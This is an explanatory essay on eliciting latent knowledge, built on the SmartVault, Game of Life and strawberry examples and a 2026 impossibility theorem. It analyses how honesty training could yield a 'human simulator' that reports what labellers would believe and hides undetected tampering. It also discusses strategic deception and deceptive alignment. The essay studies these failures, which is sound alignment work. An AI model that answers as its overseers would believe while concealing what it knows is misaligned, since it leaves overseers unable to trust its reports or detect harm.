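# When honesty training produces a human simulator, and what capability that requires

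## Two ways for a model to pass honesty training

Honesty training means training an AI model on questions with human-approved answers so that it will report what it knows. Labellers are the people who judge the answers used in training, whether alone or with AI help. A capable model may learn facts about the world, or about the effects of its own actions, that nobody overseeing it has noticed. Developers want honesty training so that people can learn these facts by asking the model.

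Labellers mark answers against their own beliefs, so a model can earn full marks either by reporting what it knows or by working out what the labellers would say. Both methods give the same answers when the labellers are right. They give different answers on facts that the model knows but the labellers cannot find out, which are known as the knowledge gap. Whether a model could imitate its labellers, whether training would lead it to do so, and when the difference would start to matter are separate questions.

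### Training on the questions people can answer

Developers start by training the model on questions that people can answer with confidence, because they have no reliable answer key for any others. They compare the model's answer to each question with the approved one, then adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty called the loss. After many rounds, the model answers such questions well. But its value lies in answering questions that people can't, and there the developers rely on the hope that it will still be honest. Paul Christiano's post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* asks whether a model that learned honesty on checkable questions would stay honest on uncheckable ones.

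*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay explainer from Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example of how this training can go wrong. A language model is asked what happens if you break a mirror and answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. The trainer marks that answer wrong and marks "nothing, that's a superstition" right, then does the same for stepping on a crack. These examples also fit the rule of calling everything a superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket, so the trainer adds an example about the fork. Each new example rules out a few more wrong rules, but none of them can rule out "give the answer the questioner believes", because the questioner decides which answers are marked right.

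### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are moving parts that might shut a door or spring a trap. No person can operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI does it. The central part of the AI is a predictor, which takes in recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, works out what is happening, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, developers train another model to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for a sequence of actions whose video would rate well.

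Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge by the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same video as a plan that loses the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, people rate the result as good, and training pushes the vault's AI towards helping thieves with the tape.

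Christiano and colleagues grant that more cameras would help, but they do not want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat them all. A person sent to inspect the vault is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself.

Their alternative is to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. This makes sense only if the AI has the answer. They think it does, because a predictor must somehow take the hacking into account to predict correctly what a hacked camera will show. They don't formally define knowledge, but they give three informal signs of it: some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, that feature is part of why the model predicts well, and the model can predict how people use the words in the question. They also keep to questions with clear answers, such as whether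 the diamond has left the room, and exclude ones like whether a strawberry that an AI assembled from scratch counts as a real strawberry. This restriction lets them say that a model knew better without first settling what belief is for a machine. They concede that, for now, human judgment decides what counts as knowing.

### What the two reporters compute

Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions rather than to produce video. They imagine training it on episodes in which a weak AI ran the vault, so that people can follow everything that happened. A few of those episodes include tampering so clumsy that no labeller would miss it.

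To specify what a reporter might learn, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables in which each link records how one variable depends on another, so that fixing the observed variables yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor's variables might include the voltage on a wire or the contents of each point in space. The labeller also has a net, with variables such as where the diamond is. Real neural networks are much messier, as the paper acknowledges. It uses the simple case because a training method that works in general should work there too, so a failure there counts against the method.

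The direct translator is a reporter that translates the predictor's finished picture of the world into human terms. For every variable in the labeller's net, it has a function that computes the value from the predictor's variables. If the predictor stores what occupies each position in space, the function for the diamond's location searches the positions for the diamond and checks whether that spot is inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The reporter then reads the answer off the labeller's variables, without working out what a person would have concluded from the video.

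The human simulator is a reporter that answers as the labeller would after seeing the available evidence. It takes from the predictor only the earlier footage, the sequence of actions and the predicted footage, and does not use anything the predictor worked out about events off camera. It then applies the labeller's reasoning to that evidence, sets the labeller's variables to the values a person would have inferred, and reads the answer from them as the translator does.

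Christiano's earlier post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) gives formulas for the pair. Let $q$ be a question and $\omega$ the footage. The labeller's model of the world consists of possible histories $s$, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a function $O$ that gives the footage each history would produce. The AI has its own versions, $s'$, $P'$ and $O'$. The function $c$ translates the AI's histories into the labeller's, and $\text{Answer}$ turns a distribution over the labeller's histories into words.

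$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

HumanAnswer uses nothing from the AI's picture of the world except any footage the AI predicted. In the post's example, a cat sits in the room in one history, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The translation $c$ distinguishes the two histories, but going through the footage maps both to "there is a cat in the room", since a person who watched either video would think so.

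### A perfect score for both

Suppose labellers can judge 1,000 clips with certainty, and the question for each is whether the diamond is on the pedestal. In 850 clips the diamond is safe. In the other 150, a robber walks up in plain view and holds a photograph in front of the camera. Both reporters answer "yes" for the 850 and "no" for the 150, so both score 100%. Then a stronger AI takes over the vault. In 100 further clips the diamond is gone and the false footage is too good for any labeller to detect, but the predictor's model of events includes the substitution.

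| Reporter | Correct on 1,000 clips that people can judge | Thefts reported in 100 clips with undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 0 |

A developer sees only the middle column, and the loss is computed from that column, so it is the same for both reporters. Another 10,000 clips of the same kind would add 10,000 correct answers to each row. Holding some clips back as a test would not help, because both reporters answer correctly on clips that people can judge. If people labelled the 100 difficult clips, they would mark the diamond safe in every one, which would count against the translator.

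The simulator reports tampering whenever a person could have spotted it, so it isn't simply biased towards good news. An auditor who tested it by staging an obvious break-in would find no fault with it.

The human simulator does damage when the vault uses the reporter's answers to choose plans. Suppose the vault discards every plan for which the reporter answers "no". It would discard all 100 tampering plans with the direct translator but none of them with the human simulator, so a search for plans that look good could still select them. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers would then again be rewarding the vault for tampering that fools people.

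The example shows that either reporter can get a perfect training score, but not how likely training is to produce each one. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which one gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers) would find, and at first sight they thought honest generalisation plausible. They rejected a training strategy as soon as they could describe one credible case that defeats it, regardless of how likely that case was. Predicting which reporter training will produce also requires a view about inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to pick one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

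### Truth, honesty and lying

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the model itself takes to be most probable. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the people, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, and its answer will be honest but false. Christiano and colleagues would not count that as a failure, since they ask only that the model not give an answer it knows to be worse than another. The human simulator's 1,000 answers were truthful and matched the predictor's conclusions, but only because the clips were easy. The reporter did not get them from the predictor's representation of the diamond.

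Some tests of honesty already use this distinction. The MASK benchmark separates whether a model says what it believes from whether its beliefs are true, and researchers at Anthropic drew on its scenarios for a post on their Alignment Science Blog. They first ask the model a question in a neutral setting. Then they apply pressure, such as by casting it as a family's public-relations representative, and check whether it contradicts its earlier answer. This is a sensible way to catch a model that slants its answers when it has a reason to. It would probably do little to detect a human simulator, because even the neutral answer comes from a simulated labeller. Such a model could say "the diamond is safe" both times, leaving no contradiction to find.

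Astral Codex Ten says the simulator would "lie to us", which is a natural way to talk but implies more than the set-up contains. A human liar has both the truth and the falsehood in mind and chooses the falsehood for a reason. The simulator uses the footage to predict what a person would believe, and answers accordingly. It never has to look up where the diamond really is, so it need not represent its answer as false, and it need not want anyone to believe it. The system as a whole does contain the information that the diamond has gone, and in that sense it knows the truth.

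Formal work on deception mostly concerns deception that serves a goal. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as something agents may do to achieve their goals, and defines it within structural causal games, which are mathematical descriptions of games that record what causes what. In the paper's experiments with language models, the goal was a good evaluation for truthfulness. A model with that goal might match the human simulator on all 1,100 clips and could still behave differently later. Strategic deception means saying what one believes is false in order to advance a goal, so a model engaged in it can change its answers when that would serve the goal, whereas a bare simulator keeps giving the labeller's answer.

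*Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems, defines AI "lies" without referring to motives, as falsehoods that are "actively selected for". Whether the simulator's false answers fit this definition depends on the labels. If all 1,000 labels are correct, training never rewarded a falsehood, and the 100 wrong answers are a by-product. A single mistaken label would change that, because training would then have rewarded a false answer directly.

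*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues instead that the simulator's fault is that the reporter reasons on its own when it should read the predictor, and that simulating a human is just one instance of this. This diagnosis doesn't involve deception or a wish to look good to people. It seems right about the structure, since a reporter could work from the footage using some crude physics of its own, with no model of people, and still miss the hidden tampering. The human simulator stands out among such reporters because its errors are, by construction, the labeller's errors, so the labeller is badly placed to notice them.

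Observations of existing models loosely fit this distinction. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* tentatively suggests that models can behave in ways that look dishonest without having the coherent motivation a dishonest person would have.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, developed the idea in a series of posts in 2021. The posts describe a "naive" strategy, which is the simplest form of honesty training, and two policies that a model might learn from it. The "intended" policy answers honestly to the best of the model's ability. The "instrumental" policy answers well only because good answers bring a low loss, and it can produce them by predicting what people would say. In one of Christiano's examples, a model understands the world well enough to predict that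 someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When people ask about Alice, the intended policy mentions the blackmail, but the instrumental policy may not.

The word "instrumental" still suggests an ulterior aim, and Christiano saw a close relation to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to achieve a later goal. The report that Christiano, Cotra and Xu published in December 2021 instead uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator", which name two computations. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That mapping is hard when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and people use different concepts to represent the world.

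Christiano and colleagues credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had taken an interest in the problem long before, and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" as containing essentially the same counterexample. Yudkowsky emphasized mistakes in the training answers, which a copy of the labeller would reproduce. Christiano and colleagues were more worried that training could settle on the human simulator even if the labellers never made a mistake.

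## The case that a good model of human beliefs is enough

A reporter does not need goals to pass honesty training as a human simulator. It has to predict what the labellers will see and what they will conclude from it, and Christiano and colleagues argue that a capable system could do both. This makes the failure possible but not necessarily likely, so most of their argument concerns why training might produce the simulator when the direct translator fits the labels equally well. The simulator may be simpler to specify or faster to run, and it may be able to get most of the computation it needs from the predictor.

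### What a human simulator needs

In the SmartVault, a reporter needs four things to act as a human simulator:

- the evidence that the labeller will see
- the labeller's picture of the world, including what kinds of object exist, how they usually behave and how likely each state of affairs is beforehand
- the labeller's way of reasoning from evidence to belief
- enough language to turn the resulting belief into an answer

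The simulator does no extra work to get the evidence, because the predictor already produces the footage. Both the simulator and the direct translator need to use language. Beyond these, the simulator needs a model of the labeller's picture of the world and way of reasoning.

Simulating human judgment may not take much capability. Developers train on questions that people can answer with confidence, so the reporter only has to match human judgment on clips where everything happens in plain view. A rough model of people would probably be enough for that. It would miss the hidden theft just as a superb model would. Training requires a better model of people only when the labels become harder to predict, for instance because AI assistants help the labellers.

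The simulator doesn't need a goal. It also doesn't need to be aware that it is in training, because it applies one rule to every input, whether or not that input will be scored. It doesn't need a plan either. Christiano and colleagues call it "myopic" because it handles each input separately and does nothing to keep its answers consistent across inputs. A better understanding of the world or of English doesn't fix the problem, because the simulator still bases its answers to even the simplest questions on what a person would think.

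Strategic deception requires more than simulating the labellers. A model that deceives its labellers to advance a goal must predict what they would believe, and it also needs the goal and some way to tell when a false answer would serve it. So a model should be able to simulate its labellers no later than it can deceive them strategically. The failures may not appear in that order, because a model can be able to simulate its labellers without training ever making the reporter answer that way.

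### When perfect labels leave a tie

Suppose the labellers never make a mistake. Let $L(r)$ be the loss of a reporter $r$ on the training questions, and let $R(r)$ be some cost that the training method attaches to the rule itself, such as its length or its running time. Training then looks for the reporter that minimizes

$$L(r)+\lambda R(r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the cost of the rule counts. The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, so $L$ is equal for both, and the choice falls entirely to $R$. This holds however small $\lambda$ is. (A single predictable mistake in the labels would break the tie in the simulator's favour.)

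Astral Codex Ten describes the AI in this position as deciding for inscrutable reasons or just flipping a coin, but the coin is a little misleading because training methods systematically favor some solutions over others, even when nobody has written a penalty into the formula. Developers often add further biases on purpose. They may stop training early, before the model has fitted every quirk of the data, or use weight decay, which pulls the model's internal numbers towards zero. Christiano and colleagues treat both as rough ways of penalizing complexity.

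These leanings already help rule out the endless absurd rules that fit perfect training answers, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets such cases aside because realistic training would avoid them. This seems right, since the exception makes the rule longer without improving its training answers. But the human simulator follows the same procedure before and after the vault's AI becomes stronger, so a general preference for tidy rules gives no obvious reason to expect the translator instead.

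### Which rule is shorter

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it down. A preference for short rules is a convenient stand-in for the inductive bias of neural networks, but an argument about description length applies to real training only to the extent that gradient descent tends to find short rules.

At first sight, the translator seems simpler than the simulator. It has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's model, while the simulator needs the concepts, all the relations among them and a procedure for drawing conclusions. The difference is even larger if the reporter answers only questions about where diamonds are. The translator can then leave out nearly everything else people know, but the simulator still needs most of the human model to answer even one kind of question as a person would.

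Christiano and colleagues reply that the two lengths depend on different things. Write $n$ for the size of the predictor's model. Then, roughly,

$$K_{\text{simulator}}\approx k,\qquad K_{\text{translator}}\approx g(n).$$

The constant $k$ covers the human model, the human way of reasoning and the step of reading off the footage. Making the predictor a thousand times larger does not change $k$, because the labellers are the same. The translator's length $g(n)$ can grow, with no obvious upper bound. If it keeps growing, the simulator becomes the shorter rule once the predictor is large enough.

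Their example is a reporter that reports how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the translation is fairly direct. If it models the world as molecules, the translator must also identify which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and further layers of atoms and then fields would make the translation more complex. The human model of a room with people in it stays the same in each case.

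The authors think an AI is unlikely to simply reason at a deeper level of physics than people do, and they concede that this example could not go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal categories correspond to no concept that people would recognize. They point to large language models, which contain some structures that researchers can recognize and much that they can't. They also grant that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

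A predictor that represents a million facts people don't know, all in familiar terms, would not need a much longer translator. The translator's length grows with the difference between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so larger models need longer translators only if their concepts are less like ours. $k$ is also not small, since it covers whatever people draw on when they interpret what they see. The comparison shows that a crossing point could exist, but not where it is or whether anyone will build a model that reaches it.

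### A worked case in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the claim precise by moving it to a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce patterns that stay still, flicker or travel.

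People in this universe cannot see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large square. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of work with Christiano, a person looks at a region $10^{10}$ cells wide and $10^{10}$ high, divided into blocks of $10^7$ by $10^7$ cells. The person therefore sees a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 counts, about the resolution of a camera. A new picture arrives every $10^8$ steps.

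People use such counts to build a physics of objects. In the 2021 version, they recognize five kinds. One kind, D, has five cells and moves diagonally. Another, E, has thirteen cells and moves in a straight line at twice the speed. People label anything too confusing to name "active" or "stable". They also know rough odds: an active region settles into a stable one on 10% of steps, emits a D on 2% and emits an E on 0.1%. The predictor has learned the real rules. It considers possible histories of every cell, discards those that do not match the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict future counts.

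Suppose a question has the form "is there an object $x$ at this place at this time?" In the notation of the previous section, $s'$ is a history of the cells, $s$ is a history in terms of human objects, and $\omega$ is the counts so far. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

$$\text{Translator}=\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\,\big[\text{the cells of }x\text{ are there in }s'\big]$$

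$$\text{Simulator}=\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\sum_{s}P\big(s\mid O(s)=O'(s')\big)\,\big[x\text{ is there in }s\big]$$

The translator adds up the probability of every cell history that contains the right pattern at the right spot. The simulator takes each cell history, works out what counts it would produce, asks which object histories a person would infer from those counts, and adds up the probability of the ones that contain $x$. The paper's pseudocode for the simulator is about ten lines long, and every step filters, looks up or adds, so none of them involves a motive.

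To locate $x$, the translator needs a list of the exact cell pattern of each object, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs the human rules about objects, and a rule such as "D moves diagonally" is about as long whether the pattern has five cells or five million. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human physics takes 20,000 bits and each cell of a pattern takes one bit. With five kinds of object of 100 cells each, the translator's list takes 500 bits, so the translator is much shorter than the simulator. With 10,000 cells each, the list takes 50,000 bits, and the simulator is shorter.

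The result holds only if the patterns have no shorter description. A vast object with a regular structure might take only a few lines to specify. A predictor for a world full of such objects might also have needed to store their patterns to make its predictions, and then a translator could point to them instead of listing them again. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the crossing is possible.

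*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a case similar to the tape over the lens. People guard a travelling glider with thick walls of still cells. An adversary with the equivalent of nanotechnology turns part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of live cells that regulates its own population so that the cell counts match those of a still wall. The predictor tracks every cell, so its model includes the soup. A person looking at the counts would conclude that the wall is intact. The translator reports soup and the simulator reports a wall, although they would have agreed about every ordinary wall and patch of soup in training.

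The Alignment Research Center's later work *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the same universe as this example to try out a way of locating structure inside a model by searching for the reason behind correlations in its output.

### Which rule is faster

Training might instead favour rules that take little computation. The translator again looks better at first, because it can look up the diamond's position, while the simulator has to reason through a human's model of the whole scene to answer one question.

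If the predictor's model has $10^{13}$ variables, almost any translation may require reading a great many of them, which is slow even if each takes only a moment. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern. The simulator's work grows more slowly if people's view becomes coarser as objects get larger. Christiano and colleagues simply assume that it does, and the comparison would change if it didn't.

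They also concede a point that weakens the reply. Working out what is happening takes the most computation, and the predictor has already done it in its own terms. The translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to reason again in human terms. As the predictor becomes more powerful, it solves harder inference problems, so the translator could save more computation.

Whether the saving in computation is large enough depends on how hard the training questions are. Some inferences are too slow for either reporter, such as recovering the original text of an encrypted message shown in the footage, so questions about them don't distinguish the two. A useful question is one that the predictor has already settled but that a simulator could settle only with a great deal of computation. Ordinary honesty training is unlikely to contain many of these, because people answer its questions with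 confidence, so a human brain can evidently do the reasoning in reasonable time. For questions like that, the simulator's running time may be fixed and manageable.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach than about any they had considered earlier. They could not rule out that, on a clever set of questions, translation might be so much faster than simulation that training would select it. The argument that training would select the simulator is therefore weaker when it is based on running time than when it is based on length.

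### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

In practice, the predictor will often already contain a model of humans, so the reporter may not have to build one from scratch, as assumed so far. A system that predicts footage with people in it has to predict what they will do and say, which depends on what they believe. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse this model if developers train the predictor and reporter together. They call this weight sharing because the two parts would have some of their weights, or internal numbers, in common.

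If the simulator shares weights with the predictor, its description length no longer includes $k$ for a model of people. It needs only an instruction to find the part of the predictor that works out what a labeller would say and read off the result, which might take very few bits. The translator still has to specify how the predictor's variables correspond to human words. The simulator can therefore be shorter even when the two vocabularies are fairly close, so the argument no longer requires the predictor to be enormous or its concepts to be alien.

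This was the case Christiano had in mind when first writing about the problem, and it is the easiest version to understand. The 2021 report nevertheless puts it in an appendix. One reason is that even if developers stopped the reporter from using the predictor's model of people through shared weights, the reporter could still learn its own. For a large enough predictor, that model could still be shorter than a translator. A method that stops the reporter from building its own model would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably also stop it from using the predictor's. Another reason was to have a counterexample with fewer assumptions. A reporter could learn to model its labellers unaided in any domain, including one where the predictor's data contain no people.

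They also considered whether weight sharing might help the translator. If the predictor must contain detailed models of people, it can't be as simple as the rules of the Game of Life, and some of the counterexamples rely on a simple predictor. They doubt that this helps, because the simulator captures the human part of the predictor at least as well as the translator does. The translator would have to make up its disadvantage in the rest of the model, where it was already behind.

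These are good reasons for a theorist looking for the hardest case. The order of importance may well be reversed for someone forecasting what will happen to actual systems, because a model trained on human writing has a model of human belief from the start. But a language model has also learned to connect words with whatever it represents about the world, and a translator could use those connections. Both rules would then be easy to learn, and it is hard to tell without experiments which is easier.

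### A counterexample is not a forecast

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail and a bad reporter it might produce there. The builder can object that this world is inconsistent or that training would find the right reporter anyway. If the objection fails, the builder has to drop the strategy and start again, however unlikely the breaker's world is.

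They set such a harsh standard because they fear that a method that works on AI at about human level might fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning, and leave no time to invent another. The standard is a sensible test of a safety method, but nobody can infer a probability from the result, and they give no probability that ordinary honesty training will produce a human simulator. They even suggest that the messiness of real models could delay the problem. In what they call a caricature, a method that handles a clean model of up to $10^9$ parameters might keep working on a messy one until it reached $10^{12}$, because most of the messy model's parameters would not belong to a single unified picture of the world.

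They are much stricter about what counts as a failure. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete, and it must know better. The last condition is clearest when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A clear case is a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years would not qualify, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

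An appendix makes these conditions stricter. The right and wrong answers must be far apart, and the fact must have effects that people roughly understand. The fact must also matter to the model's success on the specific input, so that its prediction would have scored worse if the wrong answer had been true. The hidden theft meets all of these conditions, but many cases do not. For example, suppose people who blame flu on "miasma" question an AI that knows about viruses. Its answers would not count as a failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague for any answer to be unambiguously wrong.

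The 2021 report gives odds only for finding a solution. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the picture qualitatively, at 25%. His coauthors held different views. Someone could think that no worst-case solution exists and still expect ordinary honesty training to work on every system that anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues first thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they could no longer tell whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones.

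### The impossibility theorem of 2026

Five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalized the argument. It proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest model even when every label is correct.

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that show what affects what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions the AI makes, and some are scores the AI receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the AI can see that variable when it decides. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the AI nor the developers observe it directly. Developers can't mark answers against something they don't observe, so no arrow can run from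 sunshine to the score.

Their definition of honesty formalizes the one in the previous section. Let $e$ be the information available to the AI when it answers, and let $P_A(v\mid e)$ be the probability that the AI's own model of the world gives to the value $v$. An answer $y$ is honest if

$$y\in\arg\max_{v}\,P_A(v\mid e),$$

which means that the AI's model gives no other value a higher probability. An honest agent gives such a best guess under every possible change in the environment.

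An agent is robustly capable if it responds to every such change with the best available policy, or rule for choosing answers. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the AI learns of this, and developers check its answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from its other information. The theorem requires this capability only across the conditions that occur in training.

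Friedl and colleagues first show why rewarding correct answers looks promising. Under certain assumptions about the environment, an agent that scores close enough to the maximum must have a nearly accurate model of the world. If its information also settles the answer, its best guess will be right, so the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same, and rewarding truth would reward honesty. But training covers only some conditions, and outside them the evaluator may be wrong.

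The theorem has three premises. First, the evaluator, who marks answers according to its own best guess, makes no mistakes under the training conditions. Second, it makes mistakes under at least one other condition. Third, the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It follows that training may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answer the evaluator believes. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

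The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer. One gives a point for the value most likely to be true given what the agent can see, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, as in training, the same policies are best under both scores. An agent that is optimal for matching the evaluator under all conditions is therefore also optimal for telling the truth in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Under conditions where the evaluator is wrong, the agent still matches the evaluator, and its answer is no longer the best guess. In the paper's example, an engineer correctly labels code as sound or faulty throughout training, and the AI later encounters code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

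The paper calls this "goal misgeneralisation", meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Despite the term, the proof doesn't assume that the system has motives. It requires only a policy that happens to score well on a certain formula, and Friedl and colleagues note that their results apply equally to systems that are not agents in any ordinary sense.

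The theorem depends mainly on the premise of indifference, which is that training may return any agent with a perfect record. The simulator has a perfect record, so training may return it. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally. But the theorem makes clear that anyone who expects honesty training to work with perfect labels must reject indifference and have some reason to think training favours the translator. Arguments about length, running time and weight sharing are all attempts to work out which agent training favours, and the theorem doesn't answer that question. It also gives no probability, so a method that produced a simulator once in a billion runs would satisfy its conclusion.

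In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. This is slightly more than the formal statement supports, because gradient descent can have an inductive bias even when its only feedback is whether answers are right or wrong. If developers could show that this bias always favours honest reporters, the premise of indifference would fail. The restriction to behaviour does matter, because the theorem does not cover a method that inspects the model's internal workings and rewards the model for reporting what the method finds there. Such a method could tell the two reporters apart during training.

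The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. This strengthens the result in one respect, because it shows that the simulator is possible even when translation is trivial and the two sides differ only in what they can observe or infer. But it also means that the theorem doesn't support the claim that translation becomes too long. The model idealizes the evaluator as having a correct picture of the world and gaps only in its evidence, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. They prove a companion result for evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. In that case the AI must become a simulator, whereas the first theorem shows only that it may.

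## The case from mistakes in the labels

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training only if labellers make no mistakes that a model can predict. Suppose a labeller in the SmartVault example marks a clip "safe" although the diamond is gone. A simulator that predicts this mistake gives the answer that matches the label, while training penalizes the translator for correctly answering "gone".

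Christiano's 2021 post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* concludes that if developers keep collecting labels, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end at the simulator "no matter how good our inductive bias is". A bias towards the translator gives it a fixed advantage, but its penalty grows with every mistake.

### The strawberry and the button

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a wiki article last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The button presses are the labels. Each press ends a chain of causes: a farm grows a strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses the button. Developers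 want the AI to learn a concept from the middle of this chain, but their labels come from the end.

Concepts nearer the end of the chain should fit the labels better, provided the AI understands that part of it. If a convincing plastic strawberry gets into the training examples, "what this person takes for a strawberry" predicts the recorded label, but "strawberry" does not. If the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, even a perfect account of the person's beliefs predicts the wrong label, and the best-fitting rule has to take account of the peel. So the classifier Yudkowsky has in mind goes a little further than the human simulator, because it predicts whatever label is recorded, including those caused by accidental button presses.

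Yudkowsky expects this problem in powerful systems because a weak one doesn't understand the end of the chain. For an AI that knows about fruit but little about people, the strawberry concept fits the labels best. Once the AI understands the second person's psychology, it can find a rule that fits better, but it may not gain that understanding until after development has finished. Letting the AI test its ideas would make things worse. If it made a plastic strawberry to find out which concept was right, the person would press the button and confirm the wrong one.

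Developers might forbid any rule that refers to the labeller, but Yudkowsky worries that the AI would learn the same rule in another form, as a "strawberry" concept with so much detail about the object's appearance that it amounts to a model of what fools people. He is still tentatively hopeful, and suggests capping the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned it and running experiments in a toy world whose simulated labellers make regular mistakes. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's later and bleaker list of dangers, restates the argument that because human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", the best explanation of their answers includes those errors.

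Christiano and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky's "best possible classifier" may mean the most natural rule, or the rule that would do best if the training data were extended, rather than the rule that best fits the existing data. If he means either of the first two, the argument depends on inductive bias as well as on mistakes in the dataset. Even if he means the rule that best fits the existing data, training may not find a better-fitting rule, so it matters how much better that rule fits.

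### How many mistakes it takes

A rough calculation can show how the number of mistakes trades off against the length of the rule. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which real training is not, so it is only an illustration. The description consists of the rule and whatever extra information someone would need to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. A label to which the rule assigned probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of extra information, so less probable labels take more bits.

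Let $N$ be the number of labels and $e$ the share of them that are predictable errors. On those labels, the simulator gives the wrong answer probability $q$ and the honest reporter gives it probability $d$. Assume that the two give the same probabilities everywhere else. Each error then costs the simulator $\log_2(q/d)$ fewer bits, and its total gain is

$$G=N\,e\,\log_2(q/d).$$

The simulator gives the shorter description overall if

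$$K_{\text{simulator}}-K_{\text{translator}}<G,$$

where each $K$ is the length of the rule, as before. With a million labels and an error share of 0.001, there are 1,000 errors. If $q=0.8$ and $d=0.05$, each is worth 4 bits, so the simulator can be up to 4,000 bits longer than the translator and still win. If $q$ is only 0.1, each error is worth 1 bit and the gain is 1,000 bits. The simulator profits even though it still thinks the correct label far more likely.

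The formula omits the bits the simulator loses by assigning probability to errors that people don't make. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the simulator's probabilities are accurate, so people err on 80% of the questions where it gives an error probability of $q=0.8$. The 1,000 errors then come with 250 questions that people got right. On each of those, the simulator gave the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the honest reporter gave it 0.95, so the simulator loses about 2.2 bits relative to the reporter. With $q=0.1$, the 1,000 errors come with 9,000 questions that people got right, and the simulator loses less than a tenth of a bit on each.

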